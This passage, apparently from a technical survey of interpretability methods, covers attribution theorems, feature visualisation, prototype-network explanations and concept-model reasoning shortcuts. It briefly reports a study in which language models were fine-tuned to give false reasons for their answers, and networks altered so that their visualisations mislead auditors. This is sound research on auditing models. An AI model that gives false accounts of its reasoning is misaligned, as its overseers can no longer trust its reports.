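| Returning | $4t$ | $4 - 4t$ | 0 | −4 |
| Low start | $9t - 4$ | $t$ | 5 | 1 |

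For the straight model, the slope is 1 along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives 1. For the peaked model, the slope is 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second half, so integrated gradients also gives $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. SHAP gives the same values, because with only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $F(1) - F(0)$. Yet a small increase in $t$ raises the output of the straight model and lowers that of the peaked one. A user who reads a positive attribution as advice to increase the feature would therefore be wrong about the peaked model.

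The returning model has the same output at the input as at the baseline, so its attribution is zero even though its output is falling steeply at the input. An attribution of zero therefore does not imply that a feature has no effect, although it was interpreted that way in the clinical-trial study. The low-start model behaves exactly like the straight one from 0.5 onwards, but its attribution is five times as large because of its output at the distant baseline.

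### The theorem and its assumptions

The general proof uses the same freedom. It allows any behaviour for the output within $\delta$ of a feature's current value, and any number as the attribution. Outside that neighbourhood, the output follows a straight line. Changing the line's slope changes the average output over the baseline but not the output near the input, so some slope produces exactly the chosen attribution. Because the attribution method is linear, the same construction works for one feature among many.

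A model whose output rises and a model whose output falls can therefore have the same attribution. A user who sees only that attribution rejects the hypothesis that the output rises with the same probability $h$ for both models. Her specificity is then at most $1 - h$ and her sensitivity at most $h$, so they sum to at most one, and she is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The same argument works for any two behaviours, including "reacts to the watermark" and "ignores the watermark".

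The proof needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise tilting the line would change nothing. One black image or one distant training example is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include the ones in the construction, which combine the chosen local behaviour with straight pieces. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can represent any function made of straight pieces. An engineer who knows only that her backbone is a large ReLU network therefore cannot rule out the counterexamples, whether she is attributing a single backbone feature or the class score.

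The plain gradient, the slope at the input, is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the table, it distinguishes the straight model from the peaked one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine reliably whether an output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods still offer no guarantee. But the gradient does not necessarily predict the effect of a larger change, such as turning a woodpecker's whole red head grey.

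Attribution can have the opposite sign to the slope even for simple functions. For the curves $F(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the slope is $2a - 1$ and the attribution is $0.4a - 1$. When $a = 1$, the output is rising but the attribution is −0.6. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the signs disagree for about 30% of the curves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this share is always above a quarter for a range of baselines and powers of $x$.

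### Attribution on eight datasets

Ordinary training might still produce networks that avoid these cases. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, such as records of credit applications, and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, and CIFAR-10). They took 20 test examples from each dataset and, for each feature, made 20 copies of each example with that feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They ran the network on the copies to determine whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then measured how well the attributions predicted these results.

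SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and users cannot know in advance which baseline suits their question. The gradient and two other local methods did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler functions, for which a slope is more informative.

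The image result is worrying, but it concerns individual pixels, and only ten of them per test. People who look at a heatmap usually care about regions. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still correctly show that the head matters more than the sky. The theorem extends to groups of features, so there is no guarantee for regions either, but these experiments do not show how often people would be wrong about regions.

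### What the most activating image reveals

Feature visualisation examines one unit of a network, independently of any particular input. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. If the final image looks like feathers, the viewer concludes that the unit detects feathers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, point out that this process tries to find a function's maximum, which usually reveals little about the rest of the function.

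One theorem concerns how well someone can predict a unit's activation for a new image if she knows the unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Without looking at either image, she could guess the midpoint between the two values and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error if the unit may be any function, any neural network, any piecewise linear function, or even any monotonic function. She also cannot be sure of telling whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

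Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 illustrate the problem. Both rise from a minimum of 0 at input 0 to a maximum of 1 at input 1, so their visualisations are identical. At the midpoint, however, one function equals 0.01 and the other equals 0.99, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

Stronger assumptions about the function help little. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, no method can guarantee an error below a quarter of the function's range. Limiting how fast the function can change helps only if the limit is tight. Geirhos and colleagues could prove full reliability only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

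Two inputs are enough to break the guarantee even for linear functions. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, the functions

$$0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2)$$

are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), with the same values there. At (1, 1) the first is 0.99 and the second 0.01. The difficulty comes from the limited range of the inputs, which pushes the maximum into a corner whatever the exact weights are. Pixels have a limited range too.

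Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument extends to showing the real images that activate a unit most, even five or ten of them. It therefore also bears on ProtoPNet, because projection guarantees that the patch shown activates its prototype as strongly as possible. A birdwatcher who sees a red head in that patch knows one input that produces peak activation, but not whether a grey head of the same shape would score nearly as high or close to zero.

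### A check on an unaltered network

Visualisations can also fail to reflect a network's behaviour in practice. Geirhos and colleagues altered a standard image network, Inception-V1, so that the visualisations of its last-layer units showed arbitrary pictures, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. Someone auditing a network supplied by another party should therefore consider whether its visualisations have been manipulated. But most networks have not been altered this way, so the result doesn't establish that visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading.

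They devised a sanity check for ordinary networks. The units in the last layer of Inception-V1 correspond to known classes, so a good visualisation for "cat" should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They generated ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes and compared the activation patterns layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

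Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a cat visualisation produced activations about as similar to those from a photograph of a cat as to those from a photograph of a pizza. The scores rose only in the last third.

One possible explanation is that a network processes any odd-looking image differently, including visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs, one with the same classes but slightly different pictures and one with unfamiliar classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot account for the result, though visualisations may be much stranger than either collection.

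The check covers one network, one method of visualisation and the units of one layer. It shows that the network processes a visualisation differently from a photograph of a cat, even when it labels both "cat". That is a good reason not to treat the visualisation as an account of how the network recognises real cats, though it may still contain some of the features that matter in photographs. A visualisation could also pass the check and still mislead viewers. For example, if a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, viewers could conclude that the unit detects cows.

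### What the theorems leave open

All these theorems are worst-case results. They show that misleading functions exist within a class, but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave how often this happens as an open problem.

People do get some information from visualisations. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants who saw a unit's visualisations did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it strongly. However, the experimenters had chosen pairs with extremely high and extremely low activations. The result is compatible with the theorem, because a viewer's guesses about how units behave can happen to be right for the units tested. She still can't tell from the visualisations whether those guesses will be right for the next unit.

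The attribution theorem also does not apply to sufficiently simple models. If a classifier is linear in its inputs, every method Bilodeau and colleagues tested recovers its behaviour exactly. This does not help with a deep backbone, but it suggests that simpler units might be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary support for this in data on 84 units of Inception-V1. People did better on units for which the direction of steepest increase changed less at the start of the visualisation process, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A measure of straightness over the whole process was not related to how well people did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks that enforce simpler structure from the outset.

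The most practical response to the theorems is to skip the explanation and run the model, since anyone with access to it can test whether its output changes when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple procedure for ten pixels that might contain a watermark. The user tries random settings of the pixels within 5% of their current values and looks for a change of more than 1% in the output. She must also assume a limit on how fast the output can change. Under that assumption, if the output changes by 1% at some point, it also changes at least a little throughout a small region around that point, and enough random settings will probably include one in that region.

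By their calculation, which assumes the region lies well inside the tested range, about 20,000 runs detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that is absent. If the region were in a corner of the range, it would be half as wide in each of the ten directions, and the search would need about a thousand times as many runs. In either case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a 224-by-224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels.

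Querying is therefore useful for answering a specific question, such as whether the classifier still labels a woodpecker correctly when its head is changed to grey, but it is a poor way to explore. An engineer who has no idea what the classifier might depend on faces too many possible changes to test, so she needs something to suggest where to look.

### Can internal signals beat querying?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking inside a model helps someone who can also query it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. A typical input describes a car by ten fields, such as its colour and horsepower, and the rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of them. Because the researchers planted the rules, they know exactly which fields matter.

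An AI agent sees the model's answers to ten random inputs. In some runs it also sees one interpretability tool's output for the same inputs. The agent writes the rule it infers, and a second AI model applies that rule to 90 new inputs. Some of the 720 models had learned to give the true reason for their answers when asked, some to give a false reason that mentions only irrelevant fields, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

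| What the agent sees besides ten queries | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

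When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked better than any method that examined the model's internals. When they were not, the gradient and relevance patching, a related method, added about three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many individually labelled features, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did circuit tracing, which follows influence from one internal component to the next.

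The useful methods were better at finding the relevant fields than these accuracies suggest. On models that had not been trained to give reasons, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The agent often identified the right fields but not the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field belonged to the rule explained over half of the variation in relevance-patching scores. For another tool, which translates the model's intermediate states into words, it explained about 2%. Nearly half of the variation in that tool's scores depended on which field it was, so the scores reflected the model's input far more than how the model decided.

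Gradient methods therefore do provide information about these trained models, which the worst-case theorems allow but do not guarantee. With only three queries, relevance patching led querying alone by about ten points, and this advantage shrinks with more queries. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ measures how much its output reveals about the answer beyond the queries, the stated reasons and the new input. If the queries already determine the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can raise that accuracy.

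Knowing the right class of models helped almost as much as seeing inside them. On the models that had not been trained to give reasons, a simple program that considered only decision trees and saw only the ten queries scored 77.1%, within a point of the agent with gradient attributions. The comparison is probably unfair to querying, since the agents could not choose their inputs, whereas an engineer who suspects that colour matters would change only the colour. None of the methods came close to settling the harder rules. For rules with four fields, relevance patching reached 60.8% on a question with two possible answers. These are also language models reading labelled fields, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to image backbones, whose features are unlabelled.

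### Rebuilding a predictor from its explanation

SHAP is popular, which might also seem hard to reconcile with the theorems. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much information SHAP explanations carry by turning them into predictors. For each feature, they built a curve by averaging the SHAP values of cases with similar values of that feature. To predict a new case, they added up the heights of the curves at that case's feature values. They fitted only one constant to the data, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the predictions became worse than always guessing the average.

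The experiments used 13 real tabular datasets and four types of black-box model. The measure for the classification tasks was AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917. An interpretable model fitted directly to the data, which adds up one smooth curve per feature, reached 0.900. The predictor built from SHAP values reached 0.895, and the one built from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, reached 0.845.

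This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about the attribution for a single input and a curve combines the attributions for many. In the peaked model, the attribution at any value $t$ is $F(t) - F(0)$, which is 1.2 at $t = 0.9$ and 1 at $t = 1$. Plotting the attributions for many values of $t$ therefore traces the model's shape and shows that it is falling at $t = 1$. But with one feature, querying the model at the same points would show the same thing.

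Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models when the stakes are high. They believe a user can keep the accuracy of the black box and learn nearly as much from its explanation as she would from the interpretable model. They accept that the debate also depends on things a score like this cannot measure, such as whether people can contest a decision.

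The results support Rudin at least as well. The interpretable model's AUC is 0.017 lower, but its curves describe it completely. The SHAP curves account for only about 80% of the variation in the black box's outputs, and the LIME curves for 54%. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between features. A sum of separate curves cannot convey these interactions, so the explanation leaves out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate than the interpretable model.

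The omission is likely to be larger for images. Selbæk and Hammer prove that one method of drawing the curves gives the best possible sum of separate effects when the features are independent, but can fail to do so when they are dependent. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, and they depict a beak because of how they fit together.

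## Proofs that take the features as given: how many prototypes a decision rests on

The theorems on attribution rely on the flexibility of large networks. The head of a prototype network is much simpler, so an engineer who takes the features as given can prove which activations guarantee a label. The engineer can then assess the sufficiency claim by counting how many prototypes a display must list to rule out every other label.

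### Conditions that guarantee a label

An *abductive explanation* is a condition that an input meets and that guarantees its label, because every other input that meets the condition gets the same class. Usually the condition fixes some features at their present values and lets the rest vary. If $v$ is the input, $c$ its label and $S$ the set of fixed features, then for every possible input $x$

$$\bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the label of } x \text{ is } c.$$

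Fixing every feature always guarantees the decision, so the aim is a set with no unnecessary features. A set is *subset-minimal* if removing any one member breaks the guarantee. It is *cardinality-minimal* if no smaller set gives the same guarantee.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied this idea from logic to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their program frees the features one at a time, and each time a solver checks whether any input could now get a different label. For small networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, the explanations fixed 64% of the 784 pixels on average. Because the program started freeing pixels at the top left, those that stayed fixed were mostly at the bottom of the picture. A different order left different pixels fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that such a result, though logically correct,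 "may not satisfy some users".

Later methods are faster, but explanations made of pixels are still long. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) requires the label to stay the same only under small changes to the free pixels. On four networks for digits and traffic signs, its final explanations still fixed between 114 and 333 pixels on average.

The same logic can test explanations from other tools. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes a small classifier that labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchor, a tool that explains labels with short rules, gave the reason as no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset fits that rule, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The paper calls such an explanation *optimistic*. Its own explanation for the pit viper is no feathers, no milk,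 a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

They repeated the test with larger models on five datasets about people, such as borrowers and released prisoners. Anchor's explanations were optimistic for 3% of cases in one dataset and for 80% to 99.7% in the other four. These percentages may overstate how often a user would meet a counterexample, because the test accepts any combination of feature values, even one that no real person has.

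### Checking the penguin

Soria and colleagues applied the method to features instead of pixels. In an *abductive latent explanation*, the condition is on prototype activations, or the similarities between single cells and prototypes. ("Latent" refers to a network's internal representation.) The guarantee must still hold for every image.

A ProtoPNet display already implies such a condition. It gives the activations of the top $k$ prototypes, and the reader may assume that every prototype it leaves out has an activation between zero and the lowest one listed. To find out whether this settles the label, Soria and colleagues calculate the worst case that the display allows. Write $w_{jk}$ for the weight of prototype $j$ for class $k$. The most by which a rival class $k$ could beat the predicted class $c$ is

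$$\sum_j \max_{a_j} \,(w_{jk} - w_{jc})\,a_j ,$$

where each activation $a_j$ ranges between its lower and upper bound, and any constant terms in the scores are added at the end. A prototype that favours the rival goes to its upper bound and one that favours the predicted class goes to its lower bound. If the total is not above zero for any rival, the explanation is sufficient. The calculation needs only the head's weights and the bounds, with no solver.

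The two penguin photographs that shared the explanation "royal beak, 8" show how this works. The last two columns of the table give the worst-case activations for the royal label that are consistent with what the display lists.

| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Royal photo | Emperor photo | Worst case, top 1 listed | Worst case, top 2 listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
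| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Emperor score** | | | 47 | 137 | 216 | 81 |
| **Royal score** | | | 115 | 115 | 120 | 95 |

With only the royal beak listed, the other activations could be as high as 8, and emperor could win by 216 to 120. The emperor photograph is a less extreme case of the same failure. Adding the next-highest activation, the 3 for the emperor neck patch, limits the activations of the three unlisted prototypes to 3. Emperor can then score at most 81 and royal at least 95, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee that royal wins.

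The second item, a neck patch typical of emperors, counts against the royal label. It belongs in the explanation because its low activation is an upper limit on every unlisted activation. Someone who reads the display as a list of reasons for "royal penguin" would misunderstand it. It would be clearer to say that the royal beak scores at least 8 and nothing else scores above 3. The same arithmetic guarantees the label for every photograph that fits this description, not only those with activations of exactly 8 and 3.

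### Bounding the activations that are not listed

The top-$k$ rule gets its upper bound from the order of the list. Soria and colleagues also derive bounds from the geometry of feature space, using explanations made of pairs, each giving the similarity between one cell of the image and one prototype.

One rule uses the triangle inequality. The distances between prototypes are fixed once the network has been trained, so a cell's distance to one prototype limits its distance to all the others:

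$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i).$$

Suppose a cell lies 0.5 from the prototype $p_j$, and another prototype $p_i$ lies 2 from $p_j$. The cell is then between 1.5 and 2.5 from $p_i$, and ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity between 0.15 and 0.37. A close match to one prototype therefore greatly narrows the range of possible similarities to the others. If the cell is 2 from $p_j$, its distance from $p_i$ could be anything from 0 to 4, and the similarity anything from 0.06 to the formula's maximum. This pair is then almost useless for limiting a rival's score.

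Another rule combines several distances. A cell at known distances from two prototypes lies on two spheres around them, and a smaller sphere encloses the points where they meet. If the prototypes are 5 apart and the cell is 3 from one and 4 from the other, the enclosing sphere has a radius of 2.4. Each further distance either shrinks the sphere or leaves it unchanged.

Neither rule is always better. In this example, suppose a third prototype lies on the line through the first two, 10 from the first and 5 from the second. The triangle inequality puts its distance from the cell between 7 and 9, while the enclosing sphere allows 5.8 to 10.6. For a prototype off that line, the sphere can give the tighter range.

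With either rule, the program adds pairs until the worst-case calculation succeeds. It then removes every pair that isn't needed for the guarantee, so the result is subset-minimal. For top-$k$ explanations, it keeps adding the next-highest activation until the label is certain.

### How many prototypes it takes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives average explanation sizes for five of the datasets. For all but CIFAR-10, they computed the pair-based explanations on five random images per class.

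| Dataset | Top-$k$, all images | Top-$k$, correct labels | Top-$k$, wrong labels | Triangle pairs, correct labels | Triangle pairs, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |

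A ProtoPNet display usually shows ten prototypes. On the birds, a display with a guarantee would need about 24 times as many on average. The average was below ten only on the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading or optimistic.

That conclusion is too strong. An average above ten does not mean that nearly every image needs more than ten prototypes. The average for correctly labelled cars was 12.3, which a few long explanations could produce even if ten prototypes were enough for most images. Also, the worst-case calculation can prove that an explanation is sufficient, but its failure does not prove the explanation insufficient. It fails when some combination of activations within the bounds would change the label, and perhaps no image produces that combination. The emperor photograph in the example is imaginary too, so it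 is a weaker counterexample than the toad, which was in the data.

The sizes are therefore upper limits on what the decisions require, and they depend on how tight the bounds are. Boumazouza and colleagues write of pixel explanations that "minimality is relative to the verifier". In one of their tests, a fast method produced explanations of 322 pixels that it could not certify as minimal, while an established method's minimal explanations averaged 338. A minimal set can be larger than another valid set because "minimal" means only that nothing can be removed from it.

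The average of 98,000 is a clear sign of loose bounds. The bird network has 49 cells and 2,000 prototypes, which makes 98,000 pairs in total. Since the average equals the maximum, the program used every similarity for every wrongly labelled bird in the sample. Yet top-$k$ explanations of wrong labels needed only 352 activations on average. The comparison is not quite fair, because a top-$k$ explanation also states that everything unlisted is lower, while an explanation made of pairs has to establish this through the pairs it lists. Even so, it is hard to believe that a decision depends on all 98,000 similarities. Soria and colleagues sometimes widened the bounds to allow for errors that standard software makes in computing distances, which may also have affected the sizes of the explanations.

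They suggest using explanation size as a warning sign, since wrong labels had longer explanations on every dataset with errors to examine. Such a warning would be useful even if nobody read the explanations. But a narrow lead over the next class also tends to make an explanation longer, because less uncertainty about the unlisted prototypes is enough to change the decision. The class scores already show how narrow the lead is, so explanation size is worth computing as a warning sign only if it predicts errors better than the lead does.

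### Other ways of measuring similarity

ProtoPNet's successors often replace its distance with another measure. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extend the proofs to several of them. The top-$k$ rule needs no change beyond the lowest activation that the network can produce. The pair-based rules need new bounds:

- TesNet uses cosine similarity, which does not obey the triangle inequality, but the angle behind it does. If a cell is 20° from one prototype and that prototype is 60° from another, the cell is between 40° and 80° from the other, so the cosine similarity is between 0.17 and 0.77.
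- In PIP-Net, the similarities between a cell and all the prototypes add up to one. If one prototype takes 0.9, no other can have more than 0.1 in that cell.
- Some networks give each prototype its own spread, so that the same distance counts for less with a broad prototype. Dividing by the spread converts between these similarities and ordinary distances.
- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest. The upper bound on the activation is then the highest possible maximum minus the lowest possible average.

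PIP-Net's head allows another shortcut. Its weights are never negative and most are zero, so listing the few prototypes with a positive weight for the predicted class gives that class's exact score. No activation can exceed one, which limits every rival class's score. The program then keeps adding the activation that most lowers the strongest rival's limit until the predicted class is certain to score highest.

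The next table gives the average number of prototypes in top-$k$ explanations. ProtoPool has no results for flowers and pets because training it on them failed.

| Network | Similarity | CUB200 | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Distance | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | Distance, minus the average | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | Cosine | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Distance, scaled by spread | 95 | 257 | 63 |
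| PIP-Net | Share of one unit per cell | 18 | 135 | 131 |

PIP-Net's explanations on the birds average 18 prototypes at 82.7% accuracy, far fewer than ProtoPNet's 314 at 83.9%. The standard deviation is 38, so a few very long explanations probably raise the average and many are shorter than 18. The shortcut reduced PIP-Net's explanations to 103 prototypes on flowers and 30 on pets, but on the birds it needed 28% of all the prototypes, where top-$k$ needed 2.3%. Soria and colleagues recommend non-negative, sparse heads for networks that people want to verify. They also describe PIP-Net's explanations as the shortest on every dataset, although TesNet's were shorter on pets. TesNet needed 4.4% of its prototypes there, or about 16 if it had ten for each of the 37 breeds.

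They argue that the share of all possible items is better than the raw count for comparing networks, because networks have different numbers of prototypes and cells. By that measure, PIP-Net's pair-based explanations on flowers are very small, at 0.2% of the possible pairs, but a person would still have to read 250 pairs.

The geometric rules became too slow as the number of classes grew. On the bird images, the enclosing-sphere method took about 41 minutes per ProtoPNet explanation, compared with one second for top-$k$. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, neither pair-based method finished within the time limit.

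### Whether anyone can use explanations this long

Soria and colleagues call explanations of this size "arguably not human-interpretable". In their first paper, they present this as a finding about prototype networks, which need many components before the label is certain, rather than a limitation of the method. But in the same paper's conclusion, they list explanation size as a current limitation of the approach.

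There is evidence that explanation length depends on both the network and the method. PIP-Net's short explanations on the birds show that networks of similar accuracy can differ greatly in length under the same top-$k$ rule. For ProtoPNet, triangle-based explanations on the birds averaged 10,653 pairs in the first paper and 1,950 in the second, although both networks were about 84% accurate. Over the same two papers, the top-$k$ average rose from 239 to 314. Explanation length is therefore a poor guide to how many prototypes the architecture inherently needs.

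A short display can still be useful when the full explanation is long, because explanation size only measures how many similarities are needed to exclude every exception. A display of ten prototypes could fail that worst-case test and still score high on Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of consistency, which may be enough for a birdwatcher. A hospital that needs a guarantee would have to let software check the full list, since doctors won't read 239 similarities for each patient.

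Explanations can be much shorter if the guarantee covers less. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, express a network's features in terms of 150 to 300 named concepts. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the label when they erase all the others. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" alone was enough. The guarantee covers only that picture's features with other concepts erased, so another picture with a harbour might get a different label.

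The method also assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes a correct prediction of the original label to a different one. Without that assumption, the program would have to test every combination of the other concepts. An image can also have many short explanations that are equally valid. For pictures of cars that one network labelled correctly, one version of the search found an average of 548 minimal sets per image.

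### What the guarantee covers

A verified explanation's condition on the features is sufficient for the label, so every image that satisfies it gets the same label. The proof uses the prototypes, the head's weights and the rule for computing similarity, but nothing about how the backbone turns pixels into features, so it would hold for any backbone attached to the same last stage. By the test for conclusiveness, the explanation is conclusive about the label even when the class of rivals includes every possible backbone.

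For the same reason, the proof gives no information about the particular backbone in use. Only running the backbone can show whether an altered photograph still satisfies the condition. The location claim is also unresolved, even for pair-based explanations, which identify cells but not the pixels that influenced them.

Whether the prototypes mean what their names suggest is equally open. Soria and colleagues point out that they added names such as "royal beak" only to make the example easier to follow, and that training neither uses nor produces them. If the fourth prototype responded to snow instead of beaks, the worst case would still be 95 to 81 and two prototypes would still be enough. The correct explanation would then be that the picture contains a lot of snow and little of anything else the network stores. Testing whether people see the matched parts as alike could distinguish between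 these two explanations.

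## Proofs and tests on concept models: correct labels from wrong concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer names the concepts before training, whereas a prototype has no name until a person gives it one. For some tasks, the designer can also write down the correct rule from concepts to label. For example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light ahead. A car that follows this rule can stop whenever it should even if its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, because either concept makes it stop.

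A classifier can predict the correct labels from the wrong concepts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a driving network that confuses pedestrians with red lights, so it reports a red light when there is a pedestrian. The car still stops at the right times because its rule is to stop for either one. They call this a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the labels are accurate and comply with the rule, but the network has attached the concepts to the wrong things. Its explanation for stopping may cite a red light on a road that has none. The confusion becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, whose rule permits crossing red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

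### Flipping two digits

In a smaller example, every picture shows two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The label is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data include the label but not the digits. One concept extractor (the backbone together with the concept layer) reads each digit separately, and a fixed head computes the XOR correctly. Suppose the extractor reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

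| True digits | Digits as read | True XOR | XOR as computed | True AND | AND as computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every XOR right. The labels rule out an extractor that reads all digits as 0, or all as 1, because the XOR would then be 0 for every picture. That leaves the correct reading and the flipped one, and more pictures with XOR labels could not distinguish between them.

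A second label, the AND of the two digits, can rule out the flipped extractor. The AND is 1 only if both digits are 1, and the last two columns show that the flipped extractor gets it wrong whenever the digits are equal, so only the correct reading fits both labels. However, the training data must include pictures with equal digits. If every picture showed one 0 and one 1, the AND would always be 0 and the flipped extractor would still fit.

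The result also depends on reading the digits separately. An extractor that takes in the whole picture at once could report any pair of digits for any other pair. Marconato and colleagues count 15 such shortcuts for the XOR. Adding the AND as a second label reduces them to three. One of these reports the two digits in reverse order, a mistake the labels can't reveal because neither depends on the order.

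The general result behind the example is a corollary on non-identifiability. Write $e^*$ for the correct extractor, $e$ for the learned one and $h$ for the rule. The learned model fits the labels perfectly if

$$h(e(x)) = h(e^*(x))$$

for every picture $x$ that occurs. Suppose that $h$ gives the same label for two different combinations of concepts, $u$ and $v$, and that some pictures show $u$. Let $e$ agree with $e^*$ everywhere except on those pictures, where it reports $v$. Every label is still right, so even unlimited labelled data cannot show that $e$ is wrong.

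The proof assumes that the extractor can be any function. An extractor that reads each digit separately cannot output "1, 0" for "0, 1" while getting the other pairs right. For such an extractor, the XOR and AND labels together determine the correct reading, even though "0, 1" and "1, 0" have the same labels.

Without such a restriction, the number of shortcuts grows quickly. If $M$ combinations of concepts lead to one label, there are $M^M$ ways to reassign them among themselves. Suppose the car has concepts for a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, and may go only when the green light is the only one present. The other seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop", which gives $7^7$, or 823,543, extractors that fit every label, only one of which is correct.

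### When labels are enough to fix the concepts

Most concept bottleneck models also learn the head, so both parts can be wrong together. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*. They prove that a model that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts and the right head under four conditions:

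- Every image determines its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The head gains nothing by hedging. If two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, a mixture of the two never makes any label more probable than the better of the two does alone.
- No joint shortcut exists in which the extractor and the head both give definite answers.

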